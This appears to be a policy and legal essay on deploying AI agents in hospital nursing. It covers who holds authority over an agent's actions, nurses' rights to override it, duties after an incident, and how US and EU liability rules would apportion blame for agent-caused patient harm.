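### Why handing a task to software is not delegation

In nursing, delegation is a professional act with duties for everyone involved, though managers may also say that nurses delegate monitoring to the agent. The Wisconsin Technical College System's textbook chapter *3.4 Delegation* explains that the employer decides which tasks nurses can delegate, to whom and in what circumstances. The nurse decides when to delegate, stays available and evaluates the result, while the person who takes on the task accepts only what they are competent to do. The American Nephrology Nurses Association (2025) adds that this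 person must understand the task and agree to it, and encourages them to ask questions.

An agent does not take on a duty by producing the words "I understand". The nurse also lacks the choices that make delegation meaningful. A nurse who doubts a human assistant's skill can keep the task or give it to someone else, but the hospital chooses the agent for everyone, and a vendor may change it overnight.

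Good test results could reveal more about an agent's competence than a short conversation reveals about a new assistant's. But the people who bought and tested the product are the ones who have those results, so they should have the duty to judge its competence. The hospital should treat the arrangement as its own authorisation of the agent.

The code also allows nurses to delegate assessment, the judgement of a patient's condition and needs, only to other qualified nurses. In an e-book copy from March 2025, nurses "must not" knowingly delegate it to a "technology-based interface", while the version on the American Nurses Association's website has "should not". In both versions, nurses remain responsible for their delegation decisions regardless of their employer's policy. A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem by announcing that its nurses have delegated their observations to an agent.

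The code does not forbid an agent from calculating a score, and when an agent calls the team automatically, the people who come to the bedside still make the assessment. An agent that decides nobody needs to see the patient is much closer to replacing that assessment. A hospital should therefore be more willing to let software add a human examination than cancel one.

### Testing the idea that the nurse has the final say

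On 22 April 2026 the American Nurses Association brought together leaders from nursing practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy to agree on principles for AI. The risks in their consensus findings include overreliance on AI, unclear accountability and liability, and a lack of standards written for nursing. The association also announced plans for clear guardrails and an AI "playbook" (American Nurses Association, 2026). *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group called for nurses to be "the final authority in all care decisions", considered opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability, and warned that unclear standards could put nurses' licences at risk.

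The principle is appealing because it gives power to the person who can see the patient, but it is less clear when applied to the actions in the permission table.

Suppose the agent pages the team at 02:10. The nurse reaches the patient at 02:13, finds that a loose probe caused the low oxygen reading, and cancels the call. By then the team has already left intensive care. The nurse had the authority to cancel the call, but not to decide whether it was made. If the nurse had been unable to leave another patient, the team would have arrived. When an action is reviewed only after it starts, "final" authority can only mean that the nurse has a quick way to stop or reverse it.

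With the fluid order, the nurse usually lacks the authority to prescribe and so cannot have the final say on treatment. The nurse can refuse to start an infusion that looks dangerous and demand a decision from someone with that authority. Hart, for example, could refuse to give the dialysis patient the standard fluids, but a physician had to choose another treatment.

The principle that clinicians have the final say is weakest where policy penalises a nurse for ignoring the software. Scientific American describes sepsis prediction as an imperfect product that became policy and then the nurses' problem. A nurse who expects trouble for rejecting an alert formally has the final say but has good reasons not to use it.

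Some nurses report having no override. In National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, 29% said they could not override AI ratings of how much care a patient needed. Advisory Board (2024) reports that where automated systems predicted outcomes and complications, 40% of nurses could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. The union behind these figures campaigns against such tools. The lack of an override is more serious when a rating sets staffing, because a nurse who disagrees with it cannot add staff. With other scores, a hospital may have good reason to prevent edits, as long as staff can record their disagreement and act on it.

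If nurses could override everything, some would dismiss correct warnings, and a delay in treating sepsis can kill. A better rule would let nurses pause any action within their own work, as suggested for standing protocols, and require a named clinician to decide within minutes. Managers could look for patterns in overrides, but should not discipline a nurse for an honest objection that turned out to be wrong. The nurse also needs to see the reason for the recommendation. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, warns that a nurse who cannot understand why an algorithm flagged a patient may struggle to advocate for that patient.

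The American Nurses Association's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* calls nurses "the accountable decision-makers for patient care", which is a more workable phrase. It still needs the permission table, because nurses should be accountable only for decisions they can actually make.

### What staff expect and what they already experience

Clinicians outside the United States have similar worries. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses and 11 physicians in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants expected agents to take over tasks while staff remained responsible. "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible," one physician said. Nurses talked more about having to notice an agent's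 mistakes and step in. One nurse said that after an error, the patient "isn't going to talk to the AI about it".

Both professions saw promise in handing over scheduling, documentation and coordination to agents, but were more worried about work that involves uncertainty or clinical risk. Several expected to spend some of the time they saved on checking. One nurse feared never being "fully 'done'", because the software would keep running after the nurse's own tasks were finished. A permission table could ease this worry by stating who watches the agent at each hour, so that responsibility passes to the next nurse at the end of a shift.

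Participants mostly described expectations, since they were largely discussing systems they had not used. They had also volunteered, and the researchers gave them a definition of agentic AI beforehand. Still, their requests were practical. They wanted fixed boundaries between what software may do and what people must do, and one nurse wanted to know "what I can do if I disagree".

The AI Now report suggests that these problems already occur with simpler tools. The fictional nurse in Wells and Park spends a week looking unsuccessfully for someone who can override the scheduling software. A virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns then sends her to another patient. She works with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. A composite character can't show how common such shifts are, but nobody had told her who could stop the scheduling tool or who was accountable for the remote instruction,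 and a permission table would list both.

Wells and Park argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test of AI tools because the tools also change who holds power at work. Filling in the table can also affect who holds power, since managers and vendors who do it alone may give nurses the duties but keep the authority themselves. Goettl, the American Nurses Enterprise's chief nursing officer, told Hagland that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs both an informatics nurse and a nurse who works in triage, since each may lack the other's expertise.

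### The case for giving agents more authority

Hospitals and developers have good reasons to want agents that do more than advise. Patients often get worse gradually, and software can track every reading. Goettl describes a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. Staff may react only to the last number, while a model could combine the trend with a nurse's free-text note and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. If an agent detects the danger at 107 but has to wait for a busy nurse to read its message, the patient may lose most of the benefit of early detection.

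Giving an agent authority can also reduce unnecessary work. According to the University of California, every emergency patient might once have gone through a sepsis protocol with repeated fluids and checks. Its hospitals now use a model to help identify patients who are not seriously at risk, so staff can concentrate on the others. This is a benefit, provided that their regular audits include the patients the model screens out.

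Xu and colleagues see agents as coordinators that could keep track of a patient's care across fragmented services. No single nurse or physician can do this for a whole stay, since staff change every shift. The benefit shrinks if the agent has to ask permission before every message.

Developers also argue that early failures should not be decisive. Later evaluations found Epic's widely used sepsis model substantially less accurate than the company had suggested in its marketing. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and says a second version, since released, performs better. The model could have been less accurate than advertised and still improved outcomes, because even a mediocre predictor can help if it prompts staff to look at patients sooner. A hospital should evaluate how well the version it plans to install works for its own patients.

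Perhaps the best argument for giving agents wider authority is about accountability. Tsipursky expects that hospitals that use agents well will give some of them substantial responsibility, and urges hospitals to do so deliberately. If a nurse has five seconds to approve each draft, the signature adds little safety but makes the nurse look responsible. It can be more honest to let the agent act within tested limits, with a named senior owner accountable for it. This argument works only if the owner really answers for the results, and it does not extend to actions that could cause irreversible harm.

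### Outside guidance and state law

Hospitals can get some help from national guidance. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, jointly published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, monitoring, staff training and the confidential reporting of safety events. The National Academy of Medicine has also published an AI code of conduct. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, consider that code a useful framework but criticise it for not explicitly acknowledging nurses. A hospital that followed the code closely could still overlook nurses, who receive most of an agent's messages.

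The International Council of Nurses' *The future of nursing and digital health* (2023) emphasises that digital technology could improve access to care, make patients and staff safer, and help with staff shortages. The statement covers digital health in general and predates hospitals' use of agents, so it is more useful for understanding why nurses' organisations welcome new technology than for working out how to supervise an agent.

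State law has moved fastest on professional titles. In 2025 Oregon banned non-human entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles, according to the American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A policy committee of the American Nurses Association (2025) similarly recommended calling AI a tool and protecting the title "nurse" by law. Such rules help patients know whether they are dealing with a person, but renaming an "AI nurse" does not change what it may do or whether a human nurse may overrule it. Hospitals have to check their state's nursing rules on both points and write the answers into the permission table.

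The academy also describes a proposal to license AI through "digital boards" that would oversee and discipline it much as state boards do with clinicians. A board could withdraw an unsafe product from every hospital in a state, which no single hospital can do. But a person would have to appear before the board and explain the product's behaviour, so products would still need named owners.

### Duties after an incident

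The table should also assign the work that follows a serious error, because staff caring for an injured patient have little time to decide who does what. Suppose a prescriber signs an agent's draft and a dialysis patient receives half a litre of fluid. Once staff have treated the patient, the hospital has five duties.

1. Preserve the evidence. The IT manager on duty copies the audit log, the draft as the prescriber saw it, the software version and the pump's own record, and tells the vendor not to change anything. An update that night could make it impossible to reproduce the error.

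2. Suspend the permission. The owner switches off fluid drafts on every ward that uses the same version, and tells staff when this takes effect so that nobody waits for a draft that will not come. Automatic team calls can continue unless the same fault might affect them.

3. Tell the patient. The physician in charge explains what happened, what part the software played and what the hospital does not yet know. The owner should be available to answer questions. Otherwise the bedside nurse will have to explain a system that he or she neither chose nor controls.

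4. Report the event. Staff use the hospital's incident system, and the owner informs the vendor. If the software is a medical device that may have contributed to a death, federal rules give the hospital ten working days to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. Serious injuries normally go to the manufacturer within the same period. The nursing code recognises that reporting a concern can put a nurse at risk but does not excuse silence, so the hospital has to protect nurses who report.

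5. Correct the cause. Staff amend the timeline while keeping the original entries visible, and use the audit log to find other patients with the same error. The owner then changes the data, limits or approver in the permission table. The new version runs silently until it has handled similar cases correctly, and the owner signs the row again before the agent drafts another order.

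## Deciding who is liable after a patient is harmed

Repairing the agent does not compensate the patient it injured. A patient whose lungs are damaged by too much fluid may lose wages and need years of care. In the United States, the usual way to recover those costs is to sue or settle out of court. The hospital's permission table is evidence of who was supposed to do what, but it does not bind a judge or jury.

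More than 80% of American physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, according to a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group (Pennic, *AMA Survey*, 2026). The AMA has since proposed rules on who should be liable when AI harms a patient.

Medical liability is mainly state law, so deadlines, caps on damages and many details vary, but the basic claims are similar in every state. A patient can sue the clinician for negligence, the hospital for its staff's mistakes or its own, and the developer for a defective product, often all in one lawsuit.

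### Negligence by a nurse or physician

The patient has to prove four things:

1. Duty. The clinician owed the patient care. Once treatment has begun, lawyers rarely argue about this.
2. Breach. The clinician fell short of what a reasonably careful professional in the same role would have done. Other professionals usually testify about that standard.
3. Causation. Proper care would probably have prevented the injury.
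4. Harm. The patient suffered a real injury. A near miss may interest an employer or a licensing board, but it brings no compensation.

A nurse who approves a wrong draft is therefore not automatically negligent. The court asks whether a careful nurse with the same information and time would have caught the error. If the hospital has tested its nurses by planting errors in drafts, the results could help either side. Missing an error looks careless if nurses on the ward catch 90% of the planted ones, but if they catch only 20%, the hospital gave them a task that hardly anyone could do.

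Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that AI may become part of the standard of care, in which case ignoring a good warning system could be a breach. An older legal analysis, described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, advised that physicians were safest using AI only to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. The analysis also noted that this gives physicians a legal reason to ignore software when it recommends something better than usual care.

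When an agent acts before a human decides, the court may have no bedside decision to judge. It then looks at who approved the protocol or threshold and who should have noticed the result. It would be hard to blame a nurse who did not know that an infusion had started and had no duty to watch for it, but not one who saw the patient struggling to breathe and left the pump running.

### The hospital's liability

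Employers generally must pay for harm their employees negligently cause in the course of their work. Most hospital nurses are employees, so the money usually comes from the hospital or its insurer even if the lawsuit names the nurse. Many physicians are independent contractors, and a hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence, although many states make it pay if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for the hospital.

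This rule does not fit an agent well, because software is not an employee. If the agent gives the fluid and no staff member was careless, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless. Many states expect a hospital to provide safe equipment, employ competent staff and adopt reasonable policies. For an agent, that covers how the hospital buys and tests it, sets its permissions, staffs the review of its work and responds to earlier errors.

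Letting the agent act first makes this claim easier to bring, because the hospital chose to remove a human check, but it does not decide the outcome. A hospital has a respectable defence if it can show from silent running that waiting for approval was more dangerous than acting at once, even though this patient came to harm. If the hospital wrote a stopping rule and ignored it, the patient's lawyer can cite that rule as the standard it failed to meet. A hospital that writes nothing down, which some managers may think is safer, would have to defend an untested agent with no evidence that it had taken care.

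### The developer's liability

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect, which is rare in software, is a departure from the intended design. A design defect makes the whole product unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk.

In many states, a patient bringing a design claim must propose a reasonable alternative. This is manageable if the alternative is a rule that blocks fluid drafts for dialysis patients, but much harder if the fault lies somewhere inside a language model. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, lists this among the problems patients face, along with finding out how the product works and proving that it caused the injury. He adds that the defendants may blame each other. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote a report on the subject with Cohen, thinks courts are well equipped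 to resolve the legal issues.

Three older doctrines complicate such claims.

- **Software as a product.** Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which leaves the patient to prove that the developer was careless. Some have recently allowed product claims, but the law is unsettled.
- **The learned intermediary.** The maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. An agent that starts treatment has no clinician between it and the patient at that moment. The developer can still argue that it warned the physician who approved the protocol.
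- **Federal approval.** In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Clearance based on similarity to an existing device, the route UpDoc took, generally gives no such protection. Software outside the FDA's definition of a device has no approval to rely on.

Autonomy also weakens the argument that a clinician's independent decision caused the harm. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The same licence term would be a less convincing defence for a product sold to start infusions without anyone's approval.

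Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. The Alabama case, which concerned an advisory tool, went the other way. We can't safely predict from either Hilbert's account or the Alabama case how a court would treat an AI agent on a hospital ward.

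### How contracts move the cost

In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Such a clause between a hospital and its vendor determines which of them ends up paying, but it does not normally stop the patient from suing either, because the patient never signed it.

Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the hospital.

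| Contract between hospital and developer | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies developer in full | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer indemnifies hospital, up to $100,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |

The patient receives the same amount in every row, provided both parties can pay, but the incentives differ a lot. In the second row, the developer caused most of the harm but pays nothing, though it may lose some customers. Some states refuse to enforce a promise to cover another party's negligence unless the wording is very clear, but a hospital should not sign such a promise in the hope that a court will strike it out.

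Many contracts leave "clinical decisions" to the hospital, but if an agent starts a bolus without anyone at the hospital knowing, it is unclear whose decision that was. The contract should specify whose decision each action in the permission table is. The hospital should also get written confirmation from its insurer that its policy covers actions no clinician approved, because insurers designed malpractice cover for professionals' mistakes.

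### What the American Medical Association proposes

The AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. It sets out who should answer for decisions, actions and failures that involve AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Its central argument, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

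The objection to those clauses follows from an earlier AMA policy principle that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm (reproduced in Nashville Medical News, *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*). On a ward, physicians would be answerable for their clinical judgement, developers for design and validation, and hospitals for how they install the product and whom they require to use it. An indemnity clause can undo this division by shifting the developer's liability to a customer who could not have found the fault.

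In the second week of November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports three main demands:

- Physicians should have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible if they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error.

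The earlier policy was blunter on two points. It assigned *all* applicable liability to whoever makes an AI tool compulsory, and it required developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for system failure and misdiagnosis. The policy's rationale applies well to an agent that acts first, because no clinician has had a chance to intervene.

The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from protection from liability, but its example is fair. An AI system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check the inputs. Blaming the physician for the resulting harm would not make future patients safer.

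The phrase "as intended" could cause trouble, though. If a vendor instructs clinicians to verify every draft against the full record, a clinician who misses an error has arguably departed from the intended use, and so loses the law's protection when it is needed. Such a law should take into account whether the intended use was feasible with the time and information the clinician had.

Nurses have a different concern, because the November policy asks to protect physicians. If a legislature copied that wording, a physician who signed a bad draft might be immune while the nurse who hung the IV bag was not, which would give the patient's lawyer a reason to focus on the nurse. The rule about compulsory tools suits nurses better, because they seldom choose which software their ward uses. A statute should protect any clinician who has to use the product.

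### The standoff between hospitals and AI laboratories

Hospitals and developers have not agreed on how to divide liability either. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control agents and be accountable for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He also said hospitals fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' private data.

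Anderson's account reasonably describes who usually pays today, but state law does not exempt developers, and patients can sue them too. Control and liability are hard to separate in this dispute. The hospital cannot fairly guarantee the model's behaviour if the laboratory can change the model overnight, and neither can the laboratory if the hospital can rewrite the agent's instructions.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many systems are too opaque for customers to find the flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and not to impose monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

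Developers have a reasonable case against paying for every injury. A developer does not decide how many patients a nurse has, whether the patients' weights in the chart are current, or whether anyone answers a page. If developers had to pay even for injuries a hospital could have prevented cheaply, prices would rise and some useful products would never reach a ward. An agent might also prevent ten deaths and cause one, but the lawsuit would concern only the death it caused.

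That last point is also true of surgeons and drug companies, and the law still holds them liable for carelessness and defects. A developer can also spread the cost of rare injuries across all its customers, which a small hospital cannot do. The argument is stronger for harm that depends on local conditions than for faults that would appear at every hospital using the same version.

### Doctronic's insurance and Utah's shared liability

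Doctronic, whose chatbot handles prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner in October that this may be a sign that technology companies are starting to accept a share of liability, particularly for semi-autonomous uses. He also said that Utah was considering shared liability.

Insurance pays when a company is liable or settles, up to the policy's limit and subject to its exclusions, but it does not make the company liable. An insurer has to price the risk, so it will want error rates and may charge a company with poor results more. This could discipline developers sooner than legislation would. Prescription renewal is a fairly low-risk place to begin, since most patients are stable and have taken the drug before. A premium for that work is therefore a poor guide to the cost of insuring an agent that starts fluids.

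### When a shield leaves the patient with nobody to pay

Protecting one defendant from liability does not by itself make another one pay. Suppose a patient's losses come to $1 million in a state that requires each defendant to pay only its own share, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the physician, 20% to the hospital and 50% to the developer.

| Rule and circumstances | Physician pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
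|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield; everyone can pay | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Shield; nobody takes over the physician's share | $0 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| The same, but the developer has only $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Shield; the developer takes over the physician's share and must carry $1 million of insurance | $0 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

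The worst outcome comes from combining a shield with a licence like the one in Alabama. The developer argues that the physician made the final decision, and the physician invokes the statute. In this example, the patient would receive only the hospital's $200,000.

The compulsory insurance that the AMA demands would reduce the risk that a developer cannot pay, but only if the law also makes the developer liable. A legislature that shields clinicians should therefore state who takes on their share of the liability. Under one workable rule, the hospital would compensate the patient first and then recover the developer's share. The patient would have only one defendant to pursue, and the hospital already holds the contract and the audit log. Small hospitals would need insurance to cover the time between paying the patient and recovering the money.

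### What happens to clinicians who disagree with AI

Any arrangement that lets clinicians overrule an agent depends on their willingness to do so. Experiments with mock juries suggest that clinicians have some reason to hesitate. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes work in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Mock jurors considered malpractice claims against a radiologist who had missed a problem on a CT scan. The researchers compared cases in which AI had agreed with the radiologist with cases in which it had flagged the problem.

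In one case, a brain bleed caused irreversible damage, and 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed but the radiologist had not. In the other, a patient died of a missed lung cancer, and the corresponding figure was 78.7%. Both percentages were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate. Bettelheim doesn't give the number of jurors or the percentages for the comparison groups, so the article shows the direction of these effects but not their size.

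A real trial has expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, and many claims settle before trial. The study also looked at radiologists reading scans, who have more time than a nurse at a bedside. Still, the basic reaction seems likely to carry over, because evidence that a computer warned the clinician is powerful after a patient has died.

It is also misleading, because a court sees only the override that ended badly. At a threshold of 54, the Epic index produced about six false calls for every true one. A nurse who cancelled 60 needless calls over a year and wrongly cancelled one would be in court for that one mistake. The nurse's lawyer should tell the jury about the other 60, and the hospital can help by recording the agent's false-call rate for each ward.

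In other work, Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's result could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk and improve how prospective jurors judged the doctor's care. For a nurse who doubts a team call, double-checking would mean examining the patient, repeating the abnormal reading and asking a colleague to look. The nurse may not have the few minutes this takes.

Clinicians may instead protect themselves by never overriding the AI. Bernstein worries about radiologists ordering unnecessary scans. Similarly, a ward nurse might let every call go through, leaving the response team to spend its night with patients who do not need it. Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators, because the human appears to control the technology. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at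 fault for AI errors?* calls the result a "no-win" situation, in which physicians must rely on opaque tools and bear full accountability.

The AMA's proposal could unintentionally make this worse. Protecting clinicians who use AI "as intended" would clearly cover someone who follows a wrong recommendation, but much less clearly someone who rejects a correct one. Suppose an agent recommends giving fluid. A doctor who gives it would be protected, but one who withholds it after examining the patient might not be. Doctors would learn to agree with the software, so the protection should also cover reasonable, documented overrides.

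### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive will give patients a stronger claim against developers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and it remains liable for defects in updates it controls. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer rebuts it. No contract can exclude this liability to the patient. These rules address most of the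 obstacles Cohen describes in American cases.

A hospital is not usually a manufacturer, but it can become one if it substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control. A hospital that builds or heavily alters its own agents should take legal advice before it switches them on. National law still governs negligence by hospitals and clinicians, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

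The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage systems and most medical devices with AI that need an outside assessment. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must tell staff before introducing the system, ensure that the data it feeds the system are suitable, and keep automatic logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the system, and if it finds a serious risk, suspend use and notify the provider.

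These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for triage systems and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Hospitals should confirm the dates in the final text before relying on the extra time.

The Act does not itself give patients a right to compensation, although breaking one of its rules could help a patient prove negligence under national law. Six months is also far too short a time to keep logs, because under the new directive a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that deletes its logs after seven months may destroy the best evidence that its staff acted properly.

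### One patient, three versions

A hypothetical case shows how the American rules work together. A woman on a general ward is on dialysis and has a systolic blood pressure of 84. Her record mentions dialysis only in a scanned letter, which the agent does not read. A physician approved the hospital's standing protocol, which allows half a litre of fluid for low blood pressure and has no exclusion for kidney failure.

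- Version A: the agent drafts the fluid order, and hospital policy lets a nurse release drafts that match the protocol. The nurse releases it after a glance. Fluid collects in the patient's lungs, and she needs a ventilator and has lasting damage.
- Version B: the patient is already connected to a pump, and the agent starts the same infusion under the protocol. The injury is the same.
- Version C: the patient gets no fluid. Her NEWS2 score reaches 7 and the agent correctly pages the response team. The nurse blames a loose probe and cancels the call. The patient's heart stops 40 minutes later and she dies.

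| | A: nurse approves the draft | B: agent acts first | C: nurse cancels a correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Real exposure if a careful nurse would have found the dialysis catheter | Little, unless the nurse noticed the harm and did nothing | The main target; the examination before cancelling is decisive |
| Physician who approved the protocol | Exposed for leaving out kidney failure | More exposed, because this was the last human decision | Little |
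| Hospital | Pays for the nurse; also exposed for its approval policy | Most exposed, because it removed the check | Pays for the nurse; also exposed if false calls had taught staff to cancel |
| Developer | Exposed for the unread letter, but will blame the nurse | More exposed, with no clinician's decision to point to | Little, because the software was right |

In version A, liability depends largely on what the approval screen displayed. If it included a question about a dialysis catheter and the nurse ticked "no" without looking, the nurse's breach is fairly clear. If it showed only the blood pressure and a green button, the nurse's lawyer will argue that the hospital and developer designed a check that could not work. A nurse who releases an order outside hospital policy or state law is in a much worse legal position, whatever the screen displayed. The AMA's shield might protect the physician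 in this version, but it would not protect the nurse.

In Version B, the dispute shifts to the hospital's decision to buy the agent. The patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital let software give a treatment that staff cannot quickly reverse, and whether the developer disclosed that the agent ignores scanned documents. If the developer did disclose this, the hospital should have dealt with the gap. Otherwise, the patient has a failure-to-warn claim against the developer, and the hospital has its own grievance against it. An indemnity clause in the developer's favour could still leave the hospital to pay the full cost.

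Suppose that in version C the nurse replaced the probe, got two normal readings, found the patient comfortable and wrote this down before cancelling. A careful nurse might have done the same, so there may be no breach even though the agent was right. If the nurse cancelled from the corridor without checking the patient, breach is easy to prove and the case depends on whether the cancellation caused the harm.

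If 45% of patients like her survive when the team comes promptly and 20% survive when it does not, her family gets nothing under the traditional rule, because she would probably have died anyway. Some states instead compensate for the lost chance of survival, and would award 25% of the full loss, or $250,000 on a loss of $1 million. If prompt treatment would have saved 70%, the family could recover the full $1 million under the traditional rule. The amount the hospital owes for the same cancelled call can therefore depend on how ill the patient was and which state she was in.
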